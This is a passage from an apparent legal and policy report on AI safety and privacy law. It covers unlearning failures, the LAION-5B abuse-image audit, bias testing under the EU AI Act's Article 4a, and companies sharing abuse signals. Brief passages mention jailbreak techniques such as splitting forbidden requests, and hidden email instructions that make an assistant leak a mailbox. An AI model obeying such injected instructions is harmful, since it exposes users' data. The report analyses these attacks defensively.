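where $w_t$ stands for the parameters before the step, $x_t$ for the text used in it, $L$ for the model's error on that text and $\eta$ for the size of the step. If the blog was the text at step 1,000, it changed the parameters, and every later step started from the changed values. Subtracting step 1,000 afterwards would not give the model that would have existed without the blog.

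The commissioners recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models of information it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. OpenAI replied that this is not currently feasible, for essentially the reason above. When someone requests deletion and OpenAI can verify that the information is theirs, it adds their details to a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from discussing them, and filters them out of future training. The federal commissioner accepted this, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate response to deletion requests. The blocklist does not change the model itself, and it would be useless for a model that anyone can download, because users could remove it.

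The only certain way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it, which costs far too much to do for every request. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, a set of techniques that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Recent tests suggest that many of these techniques hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers stored the parameters with less precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that they often rounded to the same values as before.

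Filtering before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far longer than that of safeguards added only after training. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The developer also has to know in advance what to remove, and auditing an older data set is a good way to find out.

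This weakens the privacy case for deleting old training data. Deletion protects people from a leak of the data set, but does little about what existing models have learned about them. It may also make unlearning harder to verify, since a tester needs to know what the model was supposed to forget.

### LAION-5B: an audit that worked

LAION, a German non-profit, published the image data set LAION-5B in 2022. It lists about 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The images stayed on the original websites. Because the list was public, auditors did not need LAION's permission to examine it.

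In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the LAION-5B data set for child abuse images. He first used LAION's safety scores to pick out the links most likely to lead to sexual material. He then had the linked images checked with PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool. He also looked for images that were not yet in a hash database by finding ones whose numerical descriptions in the data set closely resembled those of the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the results. Thiel reported 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008.

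That is about one image in 1.8 million. Someone who looked through 100,000 random images would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. The total was a minimum, because many links no longer worked and the tools could not recognise every new image.

Criminal law set the main limits on this audit. American law makes it a crime to possess child abuse images and has no general exception for researchers, so Thiel's team could not download the suspicious images, look at them and keep them as evidence. They had to work with links and hashes and leave confirmation to organisations that are allowed to handle the material. These limits would remain even if everyone in the data set had consented to the audit or the GDPR were repealed. Criminal law also restricts testing of finished models, and in November 2025 the British government proposed a change that would let authorised testers check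 whether a model can produce abuse images.

A developer that had downloaded the pictures had to delete the abuse images and could not keep them in a locked archive, even if they might be useful to an auditor. It could keep the hashes and a record of where the pictures came from. LAION withdrew the data set in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of hashes from child-protection organisations. The clean-up did not change models already trained on the old version.

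Data protection law was more relevant when Human Rights Watch reported in June 2024 that LAION-5B linked to 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some with names in the captions. The pictures were legal, but the families had not expected strangers to train AI on them. Privacy law gave LAION a reason to remove links, and it would probably not have stopped an audit. A search that compares hashes and reports only the matches is among the easiest uses of personal data to justify under the GDPR. An audit for racial bias would be harder to justify, because it may need sensitive data about the people shown.

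### Closed data sets and unsettled retention rules

Outsiders cannot audit most training data because companies choose not to let them. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, while four regulators with legal powers did not get to see OpenAI's systems. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also gone to court over a demand for documents in a separate inquiry by British Columbia's office into the shooting. Companies also delete training data for their own reasons. In copyright cases brought by authors, OpenAI has acknowledged deleting two collections of books in 2022, and at first said it did so because it no longer used them.

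Legal uncertainty is the obstacle for a company that does want to keep old data for audits. The federal commissioner has accepted such an archive with conditions, Quebec's regulator wants clearer notice to users, and the EDPB has not addressed the question directly. The consent rules of British Columbia and Alberta, as their regulators read them, come closest to an express prohibition in privacy law, but they restrict the collection of scraped data in general rather than audits specifically.

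## Testing for bias with sensitive data: Article 4a of the EU AI Act

To test a system for ethnic bias, an auditor has to know who belongs to which ethnic group, but Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies to use data about ethnicity. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act has provided an exception for bias testing.

### A gap that the total hides

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs through software that sorts applications. Of these, 9,000 belong to an ethnic majority and 1,000 to a minority. The software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, or 10 per cent, but these errors could be divided between the two groups in very different ways.

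| | Majority wrongly rejected | Minority wrongly rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 10% |
| Uneven errors | 750 of 9,000 (8.3%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 10% |

When errors are uneven, a qualified minority applicant is three times as likely to be rejected. An employer that knows only the overall error rate can't tell whether the errors are uneven. Employers often know only the overall rate because they don't know their applicants' ethnicity (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*).

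Removing ethnicity from the software's inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of an agency that pays larger grants to students who live away from home. The agency uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address to decide whom to investigate for fraud. To find out whether distance is a proxy for ethnicity, the agency has to compare it with the students' actual ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode are a poor substitute because they cover everyone in the area, not only students with grants.

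The example comes from an audit of the Dutch student finance agency. A follow-up used group totals from the national statistics office, so the agency did not need a list of individual students' origins. Private employers can rarely get this kind of help from a statistics office.

EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds. Two of them, age and gender, are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so a company can test for those biases with an ordinary lawful basis. The other four (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation) fall under Article 9 of the GDPR.

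### Why consent often fails

A company may use sensitive data if people explicitly consent, but consent counts only if they give it freely. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that free consent is difficult to get in hiring because applicants may fear that a refusal will count against them. The EDPB considers consent unlikely to be free where one side has that much power over the other.

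Consent also produces a sample of volunteers, which may be too small. If 2 per cent of the minority applicants in the example agreed to take part, the employer would have data on 20 people. Even if exactly a quarter of them had been wrongly rejected, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{20}} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent, and the employer could not rule out that the software treated both groups alike.

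A larger sample would not help if the volunteers differed from everyone else. If rejected minority applicants were half as likely to take part as successful ones, the measured error rate would be about 14 per cent instead of 25.

### Whether the GDPR already allowed such tests

Article 9 has other exceptions, and lawyers can argue that some of them already covered bias testing. One allows the use of sensitive data for a substantial public interest laid down in EU or national law. Fighting discrimination is surely such an interest, and every EU country has an anti-discrimination law. A company might also cite the exceptions for employment law, legal claims or statistics.

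Van Bekkum thinks explicit consent was the only exception in the GDPR itself that sometimes allowed organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias in AI. The public-interest exception requires a law that permits the use of the data and sets safeguards, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that did this for bias correction. A ban on discrimination does not by itself authorise an employer to record everyone's religion. The United Kingdom is a partial counterexample, since its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use some sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity, though not to make decisions about particular people.

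*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) also expects the exceptions to apply only rarely in recruitment. It describes an interpretation of the GDPR under which the ban is itself "preventive protection against discrimination", because a recruiter who does not know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against her. This does not protect her from software that has learned to use a proxy for religion. The paper accepts that the ban may be a problem where sensitive data are strictly necessary to detect discriminatory effects.

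Van Bekkum's position seems stronger for most private companies in the EU. A company that followed the broader reading would have collected data protected by Article 9, relying on laws that do not mention collecting such data.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act of 2024 contained a first exception, Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The exception did not apply to deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Van Bekkum reads it as covering only bias in the data sets used to train, validate and test a system, not bias that appears once the system is in use.

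In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, was allowed, and obliged, to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 10(5) would not have let the company use data about its users' ethnicity to do so.

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sought to extend the exception to systems outside the high-risk list, arguing that these can discriminate too. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to show only that using sensitive data was "necessary", where Article 10(5) required it to be "strictly necessary". The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, and came alongside a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

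The EU's data protection regulators supported the wider scope in principle, but in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) they asked legislators to restore the strict necessity requirement. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception limited to cases where the possible harm was serious enough. They also asked for examples, because the Commission had given none.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament both restored the test of strict necessity. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives one example in its preamble: software that scores applications for public permits or licences. It does not set a separate threshold of seriousness. Outside high-risk systems, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

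| Who wants to run the test | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
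| Researcher or auditor who neither provides nor deploys the system | No | No | No |

Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the new regulation deleted it six days before that date, so no company could use it. Article 4a applied at once, while the duty to examine high-risk systems' data sets for bias starts in December 2027 at the earliest. For well over a year, therefore, providers may test for bias but do not have to.

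### What a company must do to use Article 4a

Strict necessity is only the first requirement. The company must also comply with the rest of the GDPR and meet all six of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
2. The company puts technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
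3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not send the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

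The company also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, the amendment does not oblige anyone to test for bias, so a company that tests voluntarily cannot cite Article 4a as a legal obligation. It will probably rely on legitimate interests instead. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that the word "may" in the proposal would cause legal uncertainty on this point, but the final text keeps that word.

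Article 4a applies only to AI. An employer whose managers read every application cannot rely on it to find out whether those managers discriminate. The article may not cover the student grants example, because a rule that officials wrote by hand from three factors is arguably too simple to count as an AI system.

A company permitted to use data about ethnicity still has to obtain it. The company can ask people, who may refuse, or infer their ethnicity from names and addresses. Inference does not depend on volunteers, but it creates new sensitive data, some of it wrong, about people who never disclosed their ethnicity.

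The fourth and fifth conditions may make good testing harder. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias has to collect new data to check a year later that the correction still works. The ban on access by other parties protects people from a leak or a sale, but it could also keep out an independent auditor. A contractor that follows the company's instructions might not count as another party, but an auditor that sets its own questions probably would, even though that independence is the reason for hiring one.

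### Measuring bias without seeing anyone's answers

He and colleagues designed a way to monitor hiring software using multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. The team included lawyers, computer scientists and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish job site.

In their design, applicants give their ethnicity or other sensitive data to an independent third party, such as a research centre, not to the recruiter. The third party asks for consent only after applicants know the outcome of their application, so a refusal cannot affect it.

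Suppose the code for an applicant's ethnic group is 2. The third party's software picks a large random number, say 731,506. It sends the recruiter 731,508, keeps −731,506 and deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but they add up to 2. Applicants who decline get a dummy code, which the software splits the same way, so the recruiter cannot tell who took part.

The recruiter knows which applicants got through. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two numbers for applicant $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that applicant got through and 0 if not, the success rate of group $g$ is

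$$\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i+b_i=g]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i+b_i=g]}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two parties' computers carry out the additions and comparisons on masked numbers and reveal only the final rate.

Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. InfoJobs ran it on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024, which took about 46 minutes. In a separate test on synthetic data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly.

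The trial showed that the computation is practical, but it did not test the hardest parts of the plan. InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which are not sensitive data and had already been provided by applicants. Nobody yet knows how many applicants would tell an outside organisation their ethnicity after a rejection.

The design also depends on the two parties not colluding, since either could recover every answer by obtaining the other's numbers. The third party's software briefly handles the original answers too, although splitting them on the applicant's device could avoid this. Results for small groups can also reveal individual answers. If a vacancy had one successful applicant and the report showed a success rate above zero for one minority, the recruiter would know that person's ethnicity. He and colleagues want minimum group sizes mainly to make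 the statistics reliable, but such minimums would also help protect privacy.

Interpreting the results proved harder than computing them. Under an American rule of thumb, a group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. In the example with uneven errors, 75 per cent of qualified minority applicants are accepted, compared with 91.7 per cent of the majority. The ratio is about 82 per cent, which satisfies the rule even though the minority's error rate is three times as high. EU law has no fixed threshold, and courts look at the circumstances of each case.

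He and his colleagues relied on consent because they read both Article 10(5) and the Commission's proposal as limited to the data used in development, with no exception for monitoring a system in use. The final text only partly changes this. Its paragraph for deployers of high-risk systems does not mention data sets, so a recruiter can argue that the exception now covers monitoring the software's decisions. The paragraph for providers of these systems still refers to the rules on data sets, even though providers must monitor their systems after release.

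A recruiter that relied on Article 4a instead of consent would have to explain the third party's role, because the article bans sending the data to other parties. The recruiter could argue that a masked number discloses nothing, but no regulator has confirmed this. If the recruiter relies on consent, it is still unclear who qualifies as an independent third party and whether applicants' consent counts as freely given.

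### A model for other safety work?

The same regulation treats other safety practices differently. It bans AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and its preamble lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. It also recognises red-teaming as a legitimate reason to use such a system where national law allows it. But the European Union added no exception to Article 9 for either practice. The preamble mentions tracking and reporting misuse as an option for providers that keep control of their systems, but only "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law".

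A similar clause for misuse monitoring is possible in principle. The GDPR would require it to serve a substantial public interest, be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. Preventing killings or stalking would easily qualify as a substantial public interest, but "AI safety" is probably too vague. Legislators could copy the requirements for strict necessity, access logs and written reasons from Article 4a.

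Other parts would need rewriting. In a bias test, the company needs to measure the sensitive data, but in misuse monitoring those data are usually incidental. The woman in Lyon whose conversation the software flagged as possible stalking, for example, had mentioned her antidepressants. The company does not need to know about her medication, but it cannot easily keep the conversation without it. A clause would have to require that keeping the conversation be strictly necessary, and forbid the company to use the medical details for anything else.

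A bias test produces group totals and need not affect anyone whose data it uses, but misuse monitoring can lead to a user losing her account or being visited by the police. If most flags are wrong, as in the earlier worked example, a clause for misuse monitoring should require prompt human review, deletion of mistaken flags and a way to appeal. It would also need an exception to the ban on sharing so that the company could report a planned attack. Monitoring has no end point equivalent to "until the bias is corrected", because a user might come back, so legislators would have to set a fixed retention period.

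The case for a new clause is weaker for dangerous-capability audits, which test whether a model can help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon. Testers can usually write their own prompts, so they don't need sensitive data such as health records. Sensitive data matter more when auditors search training data or real conversations. The most useful change there would be to give independent evaluators access to such data under strict controls, which Article 4a's fourth condition appears to rule out.

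The strongest objection to any such clause is that sensitive data can't be misused if nobody collects them. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the occupiers find Jews. A company's bias-testing file is far smaller, but it too could leak, or a later owner could use it for other purposes. The EDPB and EDPS feared abuse even of an exception for bias testing, and one for misuse monitoring would cover far more people and more intimate text. Each new exception may also make the next one easier to justify. However, companies already hold flagged conversations that contain sensitive data, on uncertain legal grounds, and a narrow clause with deadlines could give those users more protection than they have now.

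### A prohibition that legislators partly lifted

Before July 2026, EU law came close to expressly prohibiting testing for ethnic or disability bias where valid consent was unavailable and no national law allowed it. Article 4a removed this obstacle for organisations that provide or deploy AI systems. Outside researchers and auditors still face it unless they have consent or another exception applies, and changing that would require legislation.

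The law is still unclear on monitoring a system in use and on who counts as another party. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act that could settle both points. Companies that can meet the conditions are increasingly free to choose whether to test, at least until the duties for high-risk systems begin. Some may prefer not to, because a test that finds discrimination creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

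## Sharing warnings about abusers between companies

When a chatbot company bans a user, the ban applies only to its own service. The user can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor won't know why the first company banned them. Companies could warn one another, as some banks do about suspected fraudsters. But a warning that identifies someone is personal data, and if the ban was a mistake, the warning spreads that mistake to other companies.

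### From a technique to a name

Abuse signals differ greatly in how much they reveal about a person.

| Signal | Example | Is it personal data? | What the receiving company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a technique | Splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts | No, unless it quotes a real user | Repair its own safeguards |
| File hash | The code of a known abuse image | Usually not, until it matches a user's upload | Find copies of the file |
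| Web address | A link to a site that makes fake nude pictures | Sometimes, for example if it leads to a profile | Block the link |
| Network (IP) address | The address from which an attack came | Often | Look for related accounts |
| Account identifier | A username or email address | Yes | Find the same person's account |
| Name or payment details | A cardholder's name and card number | Yes | Refuse a new account |

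In 2016, in a case brought by Patrick Breyer, the EU's Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means to have the user identified. An IP address also doesn't reliably show who did something, because a family or a whole university may share one.

The signals that contain the least personal data are often the most useful for making a model safer. A company that learns of a new technique can block everyone who tries it, whereas an email address helps against only one person, and only until that person gets another. But a company can't patch a model against a man who grooms children by writing them ordinary friendly messages, so a second service can stop him only if someone recognises him.

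### What companies share now

In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, signed an agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

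Little of this needs personal data, although a jailbreak copied from a real conversation may contain some. The exception is the threats category, which includes "potential threat actors". Members may use what they receive for "threat actor profiling". The forum's brief discusses intellectual property and antitrust law but not data protection law. The three categories are also narrow. A warning about Jesse Van Rootselaar, whom OpenAI banned for describing gun violence, would not obviously have fitted any of them.

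Lantern, a programme for fighting child sexual exploitation, plainly does exchange personal data. The Tech Coalition, another industry association, launched it in 2023, and 31 companies had enrolled by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives these figures for the year:

| Type of signal | All signals | Grooming | Sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) | Distribution of abuse material |
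|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 36 | 33 | 52 |
| File hashes | 369,230 | 20 | 9 | None listed |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 36 | None listed | None listed |
| Account information | 6,941 | 2,283 | 1,173 | 3,795 |
| Total | 983,602 | 2,375 | 1,215 | 3,847 |

Account information made up only 0.7 per cent of all signals, but 96 per cent of those about grooming. The last three columns cover only some of the signals, and one signal can appear in more than one of them. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was producing and distributing abuse material, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. Block would have had difficulty recognising the payments as suspicious without Meta's information.

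Companies reported action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave a figure of 102,082 for 2024. The programme may have become less effective, since the number of account signals also fell, but companies report results voluntarily and not all in the same way. The published figures also don't show how many signals pointed to innocent people. Companies withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, some presumably because a retention period had ended.

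The third kind of exchange concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic identified the developers through IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (data about a request, not its text), in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum.

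These indicators can easily be personal data. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests sharing "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". The GDPR would probably not protect a researcher in Beijing whose data two American companies exchanged. But the proxy services that resell access mix distillation requests with those of other customers, who may include ordinary users and people in Europe.

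### Antitrust law as the reason given

American companies mostly blame antitrust law, not privacy law, for how little they share. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony to Congress by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director. He said antitrust concerns had made the forum's members wary of discussing even how to recognise distillation, and that they had not yet discussed how to stop it. The article supports a bill that its authors helped to shape, which gave them a reason to stress antitrust law as an obstacle. They accept that rivalry between the companies may also contribute.

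The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith, and for no other substantial purpose, about listed risks such as distillation by a hostile state or help with a biological weapon. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses. The bill is modeled on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, but it omits that law's requirement that companies remove personal information not directly related to a threat before sharing. The exemption would not cover a warning about a stalker or a planned school shooting, because neither is a listed risk.

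### A lawful basis at both ends

Suppose the chatbot company in the earlier example has banned the woman in Lyon for trying to track her former husband, and wants to send her email address to five competitors. The company needs a lawful basis for sending the address, and each competitor needs its own lawful basis for receiving it.

The sender would probably rely on legitimate interests, which can include those of third parties such as the competitors and the former husband. Necessity is harder to show, because if the woman uses only one of the other five services, four companies will receive an accusation against a stranger. The GDPR's preamble supports reports to the police but does not mention telling competitors. If a recipient is outside the EU, the sender needs a further ground for the transfer.

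A recipient can justify checking whether the woman has an account and, if so, reviewing it. If she has none, the recipient should probably delete her address at once under the storage limitation principle. But it would then have no warning if she signed up next month, which is the situation a blacklist is meant to catch. The recipient might be able to defend keeping addresses for a short period in the most serious cases, but almost certainly not keeping a permanent list of everyone any competitor has banned.

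The sender must also tell the user, when it collects her data, who will receive the data, or at least what kinds of recipient. The recipient normally has a month to tell her that it holds her data and where the data came from. It may stay silent if telling her would seriously impair the purpose of using the data, for example while it is investigating a suspected groomer who could delete the evidence. This reason is weaker once the company has closed the account.

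Canadian law is more permissive. Under section 7(3)(d.1) of PIPEDA, an organisation may disclose information to another organisation without consent if this is reasonable for investigating a breach of an agreement or of the law, and if asking the person would compromise the investigation. A breach of a chatbot's terms of service could qualify, but the exception suits a particular investigation better than a standing list. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider give another company account records, but not the contents of messages.

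### When a warning accuses someone of a crime

Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the processing of data about "criminal convictions and offences", could prevent a private company from sharing the most useful warnings. Legitimate interests alone don't permit the company to share such data, so unless it acts under the control of an official authority, it needs a law that authorises the sharing.

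It is unclear whether the article covers suspicions. A warning that someone is blackmailing children is an accusation of crime, though a ban for sending spam through a chatbot hardly is. The GDPR does not mention allegations, whereas the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 expressly covers them. A company could argue that until a court convicts someone, it is recording only a breach of its own rules. Lantern's labels fit this argument, because they refer to breaches of platform policies and the Tech Coalition warns against treating them as legal findings. But a recipient of the sextortion label will understand it as an accusation of crime, and a regulator may well too.

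National law can authorise companies to share such data. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority can license this sharing, and Dutch banks and insurers run a shared warning register under a licence. An institution that checks an applicant first learns only whether there is a match. To learn the reason, its security staff must ask the institution that made the entry. Entries expire after eight years at most, and people can challenge them in court. AI companies could set up a similar register, but a company operating across Europe would face different rules in each country.

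### One mistake, six bans

Sharing warnings between companies would make each wrongful ban more serious, and automated moderation already makes such mistakes. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users who appeal often reach only more AI.

Imagine a million people who each use six chatbots, and suppose each company wrongly bans one user in 10,000 a year. If the companies act independently, about 600 people lose one service, and practically nobody loses all six. If every company automatically copies the others' bans, the chance that a given person loses all six is

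$$1-(1-0.0001)^6 \approx 0.06\%$$

so the same 600 people, roughly, are shut out of everything. Sharing has not produced any new errors, but it has removed the alternatives that made each error bearable.

Lantern's rules are meant to prevent this. A company must check a signal by hand before uploading it, and a recipient must investigate for itself and find a breach of its own policies before acting. Companies also take extra care when a suspect is a child, and share those signals only with the company directly concerned. One of the cases in the 2025 report involved a 13-year-old girl.

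BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that the law could pressure companies to act on every signal, and might lead some to do so automatically. A company that ignored a warning and then hosted the abuse would look negligent in court, while one that banned an innocent user would usually face only a complaint. Article 19 of the GDPR offers some protection, because a company that corrects or erases a record must normally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data. This helps only if the company that shared the warning reviews its decision. Only the company that uploaded a signal to Lantern can remove it, so a recipient that finds the user innocent can only give feedback.

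### Whether misuse of a chatbot is a matter of network security

Companies that share warnings about hackers have firmer legal ground because Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises a legitimate interest in using personal data as far as "strictly necessary and proportionate" for network and information security. The recital defines this security as a system's ability to resist accidents and malicious acts that compromise data or the security of related services. Its examples are unauthorised access, the spread of malicious code, and attacks that overload a system.

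Some misuse of chatbots fits this easily. Using stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts, or hiding instructions in an email so that an AI assistant leaks a mailbox, is an attack on the system itself. A user who asks a chatbot to write malware threatens somebody else's network, and sharing the user's IP address with security companies comes fairly close to the recital's examples. Jailbreaks are more doubtful. They defeat a safeguard, but a jailbreak that produces an insulting poem compromises no data and leaves the service running. Distillation through fake accounts involves unauthorised use, but it copies the model's ability rather than taking anyone's data.

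Using a chatbot to stalk or groom someone, or to plan a shooting, falls outside it because the chatbot works as designed and the danger is to a person. Most requests for help with a biological weapon fall outside it for the same reason.

A recital helps to interpret the law but does not create a lawful basis, so a security company still has to pass the legitimate-interests test, and a chatbot company outside the recital may still pass it. The recital mainly gives security companies more confidence about the first step of the test. For cybersecurity, the EU has gone further with its 2022 NIS2 directive, which requires member states to let organisations exchange threat information voluntarily, including information about particular attackers. No equivalent law covers misuse of AI in general.

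### Coded data in the recipient's hands

A company might hope to avoid these rules by replacing names with codes before it shares a list. The Court of Justice considered coded data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It gave some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the agency could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the agency should have told the commenters about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment.

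Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the judgment as finding that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, but that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient. Whether they are depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). Even when they are not, the sender must still tell people about the recipient.

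The judgment helps least with abuse warnings that the recipient can act on, which are the ones companies most want to share. If company A tells company B that "user 4471" tried to groom a child, and B cannot find out who that is, the warning may not be personal data for B, but B can't act on it. If A sends a hash of the user's email address instead, B can hash its own customers' addresses and look for a match. If there is a match, B can act on the warning because it can identify the person, but that also makes the warning personal data in B's hands.

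The judgment is more helpful for research. A company could send pseudonymised conversations to a competitor's safety team to show how groomers approach children, and the GDPR might not apply to the recipient if nobody could be identified from the text itself. The sender would still have to justify the disclosure.

### What happened when domain records disappeared

The closest thing to a measured precedent is the loss of public WHOIS records in May 2018. WHOIS is used to look up who registered an internet domain. Before the GDPR, it usually showed the owner's name, email address, phone number and postal address, unless the owner had paid a proxy service to hide them. An investigator who found one phishing site, which imitates a real site to steal passwords, could search for other domains registered with the same email address. Even false details were useful, because criminals often register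 hundreds of domains at once under the same invented name.

ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, responded to the GDPR with a temporary rule that let the companies selling domains hide most contact details in WHOIS, the public record of who owns each domain. Two anti-abuse industry groups, APWG and M3AAWG, then surveyed investigators. *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (Piscitello, 2018) analysed 327 responses. Because of the redactions, 49 per cent of respondents had reduced their use of WHOIS and another 13 per cent had stopped using it. Some network operators had begun to block entire top-level domains (all addresses with the same ending), including innocent owners' sites, because the redactions left them unable to tell good owners from bad.

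Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021) repeated the survey in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* and received 277 responses. Of the respondents, 94 per cent said that redaction impaired their ability to investigate links between domains and the people behind them, and two thirds said they were less able to detect malicious domains. Only 2 per cent thought ICANN's rule was working.

These figures are good evidence that many investigators found their work harder, but they do not measure how much harder. The first survey went to an estimated 2,500 to 5,000 people, so 7 to 13 per cent replied, and people with a grievance were more likely to reply. Piscitello gave a margin of error of 5.25 percentage points, which would be right for a random sample but is not reliable for volunteers. In 2021 many of the invitees worked for the same few organisations, and the share of respondents who were legal or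 intellectual property professionals had risen by 16 points to 25 per cent, which makes the two surveys hard to compare. The sponsors were also campaigning for access. Neylon (2018), in *APWG & M3AAWG Survey on Whois Challenges in InfoSec*, remarked that it was not very clear how their demands would meet the GDPR's requirements.

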